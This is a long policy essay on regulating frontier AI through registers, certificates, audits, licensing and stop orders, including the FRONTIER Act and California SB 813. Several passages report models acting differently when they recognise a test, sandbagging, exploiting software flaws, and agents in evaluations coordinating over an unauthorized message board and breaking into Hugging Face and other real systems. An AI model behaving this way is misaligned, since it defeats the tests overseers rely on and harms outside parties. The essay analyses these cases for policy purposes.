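The United States has moved both toward and away from stricter regulation of frontier AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of safety tests. The order never led to licensing, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and added the register. Germany also moved craft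 trades down a tier and later moved some of them back up.

New York may add more controls. Hochul has said the state could look into requiring a "kill switch", and from 2028 the oversight office must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. Any power to refuse a registration would probably still need a new statute. In Congress, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release without a register being established first.

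These cases give Friedman's warning only partial support. Registers can make licensing easier, because they give officials staff, data and a list of companies to license. But other events also create pressure for stricter rules, such as the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other companies. Moving up a tier may also be justified if the filings reveal a danger that registration can't control. Guha and colleagues do share Friedman's worry about established firms, since heavy registration requirements could favor large AI developers over small ones.

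Legislators can keep a register from becoming a licensing scheme by putting the power to stop a model in a separate part of the law, with its own standard of evidence. The FRONTIER Act, for example, keeps the Secretary of Commerce's suspension power out of its registration clause. Developers would still have some reason to hide bad news, but a worrying filing wouldn't be enough on its own to take a model off the market.

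## Can a certificate show that a frontier model is safe?

A register records what a developer reports without confirming that it is true. A certificate adds an outside judgment, and its value depends on what the certifier has judged. For frontier AI, the certifier could judge that the developer has a process for managing risk, that it follows its own safety framework, that a model passed certain tests, or that the model's risk is acceptable. Leading developers already hold certificates for their risk management processes, but no established scheme certifies that a model's risk is acceptable, which is what most people would take "certified safe" to mean.

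### Four claims a certificate could make

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. Private firms carry out the audits. Schellman, an accredited certification firm, issued Anthropic's certificate (Anthropic, 2025).

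An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides little information about any particular model. Bologa points out that it doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls. In principle, two companies could assess the same dangerous model, reach opposite decisions about releasing it, and both keep their certificates because each followed a documented process.

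Illinois will require audits that support the second claim. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires them. Each year, an auditor must report whether a large developer has substantially complied with the act, which requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The report must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Like the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, this is a compulsory inspection. It also gives developers a reason to promise less testing, since smaller commitments are easier to meet.

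Evaluators that test models before or after release provide evidence for the third claim. Their findings are usually narrow. For example, an evaluator might find that a model could not reliably help with a new kind of cyberattack during three weeks of testing.

California considered asking verifiers to support the fourth. A June 2026 draft of SB 813, a bill on AI verification, would have looked for verifiers who could confirm that a system had reached an "appropriate" level of risk and would stay there, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls only for expertise in assessing risks and choosing assessment methods.

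### AVERI's assurance levels

A certificate is easier to interpret if it states how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. AVERI doesn't intend to become a regular auditor, though in *The Launch of AVERI* Brundage mentioned plans for pilot audits.

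| Level | Typical length | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
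| 3. High | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

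Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels depend on large investments being made soon. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

At the first level, the auditor gets access to several versions of a model, can switch off some of its safeguards, and runs private tests for dangerous abilities. But the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. The auditor could then report, for example, that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model.

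The levels measure confidence in the auditor's findings, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A buyer who sees only "Level 2" on a website might easily miss this, so a label based on these levels would also need to state the finding.

### What the EU code of practice certifies

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models makes a promise about its future conduct. No auditor has to approve the company first, so signing is not certification, even though the European Commission publishes the signatories' names. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models.

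The AI Act binds these companies whether or not they sign the code. They can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has accepted it as adequate for that purpose. Yet the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Under the act, companies get a legal presumption of compliance only from a harmonized standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request. In July 2026 European standards bodies published the first standard meant to support the act, but it covers high-risk applications, such as hiring or credit, rather than frontier models themselves.

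The code is voluntary, but refusing it can mean more work than signing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that don't follow the code must show compliance in other ways, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Why tests can't establish that a model is safe

Tests are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. A tester who gets working instructions for a weapon from a model has shown that the model can produce them. If the tester fails to get them, a different prompt, better software around the model or further training might still have produced them. Brundage and colleagues accept that a first-level audit would miss abilities that only sophisticated methods can reveal.

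Even many failed attempts to get dangerous help from a model leave some doubt about its safety. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failures, it could still be as high as one in 1,000, and a million similar attempts by users could then succeed about 1,000 times. The true rate in use could be higher still, because the calculation assumes that users' attempts resemble the testers', while attackers will look for approaches that work and share them.

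More testing doesn't help if a model behaves differently during tests, because it only measures the test behavior more precisely, and a certificate is supposed to describe how the model behaves outside them. In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. Some models behaved better when they recognized one, and in some experiments misbehavior increased when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test. Testers have also seen models deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. Access to a model's internal workings may help, but researchers can't yet use it to rule out such behavior.

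Certifying that a model is safe has become harder as models have improved. A certifier could once have argued that a model was too weak to do much damage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A certificate for such a model has to be based on its safeguards, and the certifier must judge whether they will hold against people trying to break them.

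An accurate result can also become outdated quickly. Even without retraining a model, a developer can change the risk by loosening a filter or sending requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for the rest.

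The auditor may also have examined the wrong thing. A company's public chatbot might be well protected while an internal version has fewer safeguards and broader access to the company's computers. Or the servers holding the chatbot's weights might be insecure. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess whole companies, which makes a certificate more meaningful but also slower and more expensive to earn.

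Better measurement would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose an auditor could establish that a model adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic each year. Technical expertise can't determine whether the model's benefits justify that risk, because the answer depends on what people may impose on each other. Someone with public authority would have to set the limit before a private auditor could certify that a model was within it.

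A narrower certificate could rest on much stronger evidence. An auditor can check whether a developer stores its model weights securely, whether it ran the tests it said it ran, and whether managers followed the release procedure. Even a developer that passes may have an unsafe model, but failing any of these checks is a good reason to worry.

### Buyers and procurement rules

A voluntary certificate matters only if companies are worse off without one. Bologa writes that ISO/IEC 42001 certification gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outside auditor has examined a company's AI management. Once enough customers put the certificate in their standard purchasing terms, a company that wants to sell to large businesses has to get it. Bologa expects big companies to absorb the expense of consultants and auditors and small ones to struggle with it. The certificate can therefore keep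 some small companies from selling to large businesses, though they may still sell to other customers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments also require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest terms for areas such as health and defense. This would bind only companies that want the contract. Its wider effect depends on whether the requirement covers the company or just the product. If it covers only the product, a developer can build a special version for a government agency, have it audited, and leave its other models unchanged.

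### Insurers

An insurer that covers a developer has money at stake, so it may require an audit before offering a policy, or charge more if there hasn't been one. The certificate is still optional, but it becomes close to compulsory if the developer must have insurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a step in this direction, which is for government contracts to specify that frontier AI companies carry explicit cover for AI risks. If every willing insurer insisted on an audit, no developer could win such a contract without one, even though no law required the audit. If a statute required all developers to have insurance, the insurers' certificate would become a license.

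The market for insuring AI risks is still unsettled. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. Some insurance businesses would gain from wider auditing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that one of them, the AI Underwriting Company, is among AVERI's funders.

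### California's abandoned safe harbor

Legislators can also give a certificate force through a safe harbor, which protects certificate holders from lawsuits. SB 813 originally proposed one. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued for injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that its product was certified at the time, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

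The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticized the idea, arguing that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they didn't cause. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May the bill offered developers weaker protection. Courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could still have won by proving otherwise.

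Suppose a model could do $100 million of damage, which its developer can afford to pay, and a precaution that the certificate doesn't require would lower the chance of that damage by two percentage points at a cost of $1 million. A developer that expects to pay for any damage will take the precaution, because it saves $2 million on average. If the presumption means that victims win only 40% of the time, the average saving falls to $800,000 and the developer skips the precaution. With full immunity, the precaution saves the developer nothing. A safe harbor therefore makes safety depend much more on the certifier's standard, and the certifier would have to foresee every precaution worth taking.

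A safe harbor also puts pressure on companies to get certified, because those that don't would face legal costs that their certified rivals avoid and would probably pay more for insurance. For a developer with many potential victims and enough assets to be worth suing, the certificate might be mandatory in practice. A developer with few assets would gain less from the protection because it has less to lose in a lawsuit.

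CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that later drafts dropped the presumption. The version that the state Senate passed in January 2026 still let developers seek voluntary certification, which the certifier could revoke at any time, according to *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September omits voluntary certification. Instead, California will designate auditors as qualified, using criteria that a state agency must develop by January 1, 2028, but no company has to hire one.

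The safe harbor is now only a rule of evidence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause refers only to whether the audit took place, not to how well the system did in it.

Even this could put some pressure on developers to get audited. Under the law, failing to meet a standard can't establish liability by itself. But if most large developers have audits, a victim's lawyer may ask why the defendant had none, and a cautious company may buy one to avoid the question. The California Chamber of Commerce similarly warned about an earlier draft, saying the state's standards might become "de facto regulatory benchmarks" without the usual safeguards of formal rulemaking.

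### The case for certification

Certification leaves the market open to companies that have not been audited. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a first-level audit would cost at most 0.06% of a developer's $1 billion budget, but could cost 6% to 12% of a $5 million budget. A license that required such an audit would make the smaller company pay for it before operating, whereas certification lets the company release its product first and seek a certificate when customers ask for one.

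Certifiers can also try different methods. Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, argues that legislators shouldn't fix one testing method in law, because AI is hard to measure and changes too fast. It prefers competing verifiers that can improve their methods without waiting for a new statute. Fathom made this argument in support of the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers would need licenses, but it applies at least as well to voluntary certificates. Fathom has a stake in the debate, since it told California legislators in 2025 that it was qualified to become a certifier under SB 813.

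The libertarian Reason Foundation saw similar advantages in SB 813's original plan. In *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, it praised voluntary certification as a way to manage risk without heavy-handed regulation, but warned legislators against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify companies.

Flexibility is valuable while nobody knows which tests work. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A bad certificate is easier to abandon than a bad license because companies can stop buying it. But competition improves standards only if customers can tell a strict certifier from a lenient one. Privacy seals on websites suggest that customers often can't, and a developer may prefer the most lenient certifier.

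### Who will pay to protect strangers?

The main objection to relying on certification is that customers have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect only other people. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is popular, but companies may be buying it because it reassures customers about risks to themselves, so its popularity doesn't show that customers would pay to protect others.

Some customers do bear part of the risk that a model poses to others. If a company's AI agent damages another firm's systems, that firm may sue the company as well as the agent's developer. Large customers therefore have some reason to ask how well a developer controls its agents, and they have the resources to read an audit report. This incentive works best for harms that a court can trace to a particular customer. Customers have no such reason to worry about someone else's misuse of the same model.

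Insurers have a broader interest in safety, because a developer's policy could cover harm to anyone. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, so one that has promised to pay up to $500 million would lose the same amount in a $50 billion disaster as in a $500 million one. It has reason to prevent both, but no reason to spend more on preventing the larger one if they are equally likely. Its incentive to prevent harm is therefore weakest, relative to the size of the harm, for the catastrophes that worry legislators most.

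Governments are the most promising buyers in this respect. A government that buys AI for its hospitals would also have to respond to an epidemic, so it has a reason to care about safeguards that do nothing for the hospitals. It could use its contracts to ask for protection that private customers wouldn't pay for. Officials would have to write those terms deliberately, because a purchasing department that looks only at price and performance won't ask for more protection than private customers do.

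Even when customers are indifferent, a damaging audit can embarrass a company in front of employees, investors and legislators, who may care about strangers more than its customers do. But a developer that fails a voluntary audit will usually prefer to keep the result quiet. Illinois deals with this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their audits, whatever the auditors find. Publicity then puts more pressure on developers than it would if only successful companies displayed a certificate, but this depends on making the audit compulsory.

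These pressures work only if a developer wants something from others, such as a contract, an insurance policy or a good reputation. A developer that gives away its model's weights and cares little about these things can ignore certification.

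## Should a frontier model need a license before training or release?

Unlike certification, licensing makes it illegal for a developer to proceed without permission. Legislators could require a license before a developer trains a frontier model, before it releases one, or both. They could also allow release without a license and give officials the power to halt a model that looks dangerous.

### From Altman's testimony to the MONITOR Act

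Licensing became a serious proposal in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. License holders would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents.

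In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies discussed requiring a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and also to develop one. They thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, where weaker rules seemed inadequate, and that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

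The previous U.S. Congress did not pass a bill that would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, and he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the country's lead in AI.

Federal policy has so far relied on cooperation. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews for advanced models, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Of the bills now before Congress, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman asked for in 2023.

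### A scheme with two gates

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how licensing could work in stages. The scheme would cover only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval to begin a large training run and a second approval to deploy the finished model, based on experiments that show the model is safe. Monitoring would continue after deployment.

Approval to train and approval to release have to rest on different evidence. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator can judge only the developer and its plans, such as how it will protect the weights and what it will do if the model shows a dangerous ability during training. Approval to train is therefore close to a license for the firm, while approval to release is a form of product approval.

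Salvador names five difficulties. A developer might deploy a model without permission. The regulator has to specify what makes a model ready for deployment, find experiments that give reliable answers, filter out safe models before they enter the process, and keep the overhead down. Reliable experiments seem the hardest to get, since tests can't rule out every danger.

### What drug approval depends on

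People who favor licensing often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask what makes drug approval work and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed.

The testing and the veto strengthen each other. The FDA can insist on well-run trials because a company can't sell a drug without them. Companies test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do. They also have reason to behave well after an approval, because they earn more from new products than from old ones and will soon need another approval.

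These incentives would probably work on AI developers, which also depend on new products. A power to halt models creates only weak incentives of this kind, because officials must find evidence of danger before they can stop a model, and a developer that runs few tests produces little such evidence.

The rest of the comparison is less favorable, because a model can change after approval, whereas a drug is the same molecule in the pharmacy as it was in the trial. These changes also make evidence harder to pool. The FDA can learn from thousands of patients who took the same drug, but officials may learn little about one version of a model from an incident with another.

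Drug reviewers also know most of what could go wrong. Liver damage, for example, has standard measurements and happens often enough in trials for statistics to be useful. Reviewers of frontier AI may be able to name a harm but not estimate its probability, or may not think of it at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

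A drug left on the shelf after failing its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a model can do harm before it is approved. Thieves can steal its weights during development and run their own copy. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should begin with large training runs, major modifications or the operation of the data centers that hold the models.

Even the FDA struggles to enforce its rules after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. They also count more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies, and no agency has close to that capacity for frontier AI.

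Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out an approval system. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center operators may be able to detect it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small enough for a regulator to know them all. Several kinds of testing, including studies of a model's internal workings and trials in realistic settings, could make up for each other's weaknesses. They put most emphasis on governments learning from other AI rules and better test methods what an approval system would need.

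On this view, New York's incident reports and Illinois's audits are useful preparation for a license even if none follows. But detection may have become harder since Carpenter and Ezell wrote, because better algorithms now let some developers build frontier models with less computation.

### How a stop order would work

Under a stop-order system, a developer can release a model without permission, and the government has to act to halt it. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending.

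The order can cover development and internal use as well as deployment. The Secretary can also make it narrow, for example by forbidding one use of a model, cutting off one group of users, or allowing the model to run only with specified safeguards.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the risk is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision or after 45 days in total, whichever comes first, unless a final order replaces it.

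A final order requires a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding. A model could therefore be off the market for up to 135 days before the first renewal. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation.

The power is stronger than it first appears, because a developer can't avoid an order by transferring the model to an affiliate. The order also covers versions of the model that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This coverage handles modified models better than most approval schemes do, because the government doesn't have to decide in advance which modifications create a new product.

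### Who has to prove what

The rival proposals differ widely on who bears the burden of proof. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before it could stop a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

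Senate negotiators have discussed something closer to the FRONTIER Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The negotiators hadn't published a text when these reports appeared in September.

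| Proposal | What keeps a model off the market | Who must prove what | When a court gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| License before release | The lack of an approval | The developer must satisfy the regulator | Usually after a refusal, if the developer sues |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | An order from the Secretary of Commerce | At the hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence"; in court, the developer must show that the final order was unlawful | After a final order |
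| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal court's order | The Commerce Department must persuade the court | Before any order |
| Senate draft | A government decision to block the release | The developer may have to prove reasonable steps on request; the burden in court is not public | After the decision, if the developer sues |

The FRONTIER Act puts a lighter burden on the government than it seems to. The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary has chosen, and "adequate evidence" is a low standard. A judge reviewing the final order decides whether it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, and so can uphold a decision that he or she would not have made. The order stays in effect during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

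The burden of proof matters more than usual here because the evidence about most frontier models is inconclusive. Suppose that tests of ten models show one to be clearly dangerous and two to be clearly too weak to cause a catastrophe, and leave the other seven in doubt. A licensing system that required proof of safety would allow the release of only the two weak models, while a court that required proof of danger before blocking a release would also allow the seven in doubt.

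A licensing agency doesn't have to require proof of safety, though. It could use the more workable standard in the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. The agency would still have to make difficult guesses about the seven doubtful models, but it wouldn't have to refuse them all.

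The Senate has moved slowly. In mid-September there was no timetable for votes on Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from Hawley or Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal were by then pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By the end of the month, the Senate negotiations had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

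The House has been more active. On November 19, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and by early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Most of the current proposals would give the government a way to stop a model, but only the MONITOR Act would require prior approval for every advanced model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been using an unauthorized message board to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

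Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. A license for release would not have covered these incidents, because the models were still being tested. It might even have made such incidents more common, since a developer seeking approval would have to run more tests of this kind.

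A license to train would not have been enough either if it ended with training. The danger arose between Salvador's two gates, after the model existed but before anyone proposed to deploy it. The training license would therefore need to set conditions for testing and internal use, such as keeping the agents effectively separated from the internet. An inspector can check a condition like this more easily than whether a model is safe. Such conditions resemble the basic precautions that seem to have made midwife licensing effective.

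Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act applies to internal use, so the Secretary could in principle have halted the evaluation. The agents' conduct also appears to be of a kind the bill covers. But the bill's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and a break-in at one company would not normally do that much harm. The Secretary would have had to argue that agents capable of this attack were about to cause something far worse.

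The bill sets a much lower threshold for reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, and objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. The Hugging Face case supports this, because a loss of control has to be reported but doesn't by itself let anyone order the developer to stop.

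A stop order may also come too late to halt an attack, because officials have to hear about it first and agents working in large numbers may have finished by then. It is more useful for preventing a repeat, for example by forbidding further tests until the developer has repaired its isolation.

Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the act because of the break-in. Anthropic's draft creates obstacles to halting a model, but it already has provisions on containment failures, which Hashim counts among its improvements on the FRONTIER Act.

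Another remedy would be to lower the threshold for orders about testing. Pausing an internal experiment burdens the public much less than withdrawing a product that millions of people use, so it would make sense to let the Secretary order a pause on weaker evidence, perhaps whenever a model has attacked an outside system, regardless of the damage.

### What a long review would cost

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) gives a way to judge the cost of waiting. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In November METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling every 3.6 months. Over a review that lasts *m* months, the frontier therefore advances by a factor of

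2^(m ÷ 3.6).

On trend, models' time horizons grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. In November, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If one of them had entered a six-month review then, the trend would have reached about 85 hours by the end of the review. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, and a review of that length would correspond to nearly a sevenfold gain. A 30-day review would correspond to a gain of about 20%.

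A time horizon three times as long doesn't mean three times the benefit or danger. If developers kept working at the same speed, a six-month wait before every release would not slow progress, but it would keep the public six months behind them. People would wait longer for medical research tools and for better ways to find security flaws, including flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

Requiring a license only for release would also widen the gap between the models that developers use internally and the ones that outsiders can examine. Independent researchers would be studying models with a third of the current time horizon, while companies used the most capable systems internally, where the license wouldn't apply. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that unreleased systems can still endanger people outside the company.

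Whether the delay is worth it depends on how often the review catches a dangerous model and how much harm that model would have done before anyone could stop it. Suppose a new model is worth $1 billion a month more to its users than the model it replaces, so a six-month review costs $6 billion. Suppose also that one model in 100 would cause a catastrophe too quickly for a stop order to help, and that the review catches half of these. Reviewing 200 models would then prevent one catastrophe on average, at a cost of $1.2 trillion, so the delay is worth it only if the catastrophe would do more damage than that. If the review took one month and caught the same share of dangerous models, the threshold would drop to $200 billion.

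These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows why the case for licensing rests on very large and very fast disasters. A catastrophe that barely met the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion would not justify holding back every model, and a slower disaster would leave time for a stop order. A severe pandemic could well cost more than $1.2 trillion.

Drug law offers a compromise between a license and a stop order. A company that wants to begin testing a new drug on people applies to the FDA and can start after 30 days unless the agency puts the study on hold. If a frontier developer had to give notice and wait 30 days before releasing a model, officials could examine the model and block its release if necessary. If they did not act in time, the developer could go ahead. But the agency would have to examine the model within a month, and the developer would need to submit its test results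 with the notice.

### Capture by leading developers

Many people were suspicious because Altman himself proposed a license. Guha and colleagues warned that licensing could entrench established companies, which can afford the requirements and may help write them. Research on licensed occupations solidly supports this worry, since licensing usually reduces entry.

Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation may depend on an industry having few companies, because a regulator can watch a handful of developers but not hundreds. Licensing also tends to keep an industry small. A small industry would suit both the regulator and the companies it regulates, so neither would have much reason to welcome newcomers.

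Legislators can limit the damage licensing does to competition. If a license applies only to developers that spend billions of dollars, it burdens established companies, and a smaller rival does not need one until it is close to the frontier. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the licensing body's staff. An agency could also publish its reasons for each decision, so that outsiders could see whether it held new applicants to a higher standard.

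Altman's reversal suggests that leading developers don't always expect to gain from a license. Anthropic also uses its draft more to resist government control than to seek protection from rivals. This weakens the claim that licensing is a scheme by the large labs, but not the warning about capture, because a profession can oppose a license at first and later learn to use it to its advantage.

Companies can also capture a regulator that doesn't issue licenses. If they face only stop orders, they will try to influence the officials who issue them and the definition of a catastrophic risk. Capture of this kind leads the regulator to do too little, while captured licensing officials can be lenient with favored companies and harsh with all the others.

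### Political abuse

A government could use its power over models to punish a company that had criticized it, or to demand that chatbots describe its policies more favorably. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects this fear, and he describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch". He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who concludes that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

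The FRONTIER Act includes some safeguards on the power to halt a model. The Secretary must notify Congress of any order within three days and publish final orders, with redactions. A second provisional order must be based on materially different facts, so the Secretary can't keep a model off the market by repeating the same 45-day order. Even the president could halt a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8.

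Still, 45 days is a long time for a company to lose its main product without a judge looking at the reasons. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution, but a company that accepted the law and accused the Secretary of using it for revenge might not qualify. If the Secretary let the order lapse without issuing a final one, the company might never get a ruling.

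Anthropic's draft guards against this by requiring a court's consent, but that would slow the response to a real emergency. A compromise would let the Secretary halt a model immediately and require a judge to confirm the order within a few days. Judges already handle urgent cases in roughly this way when they grant temporary restraining orders. The judge could give weight to the government's technical assessment while checking for signs of retaliation.

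A vindictive official can punish a company more easily through licensing than through a stop order. The official can ask for more tests or delay the application without signing a decision that a court could review. A stop order has a date, an author and a stated reason. A licensing system needs a firm deadline, with automatic approval if the agency misses it, to offer similar protection. However, an overworked agency might then let a bad model through.

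### Foreign and open-weight models

A US license can't prevent a developer abroad from training a dangerous model and publishing the weights. If foreign developers were six months behind, a six-month review before release could erase American products' lead on the market, although American companies would still have newer models internally. American customers might then turn to foreign models with weaker safeguards.

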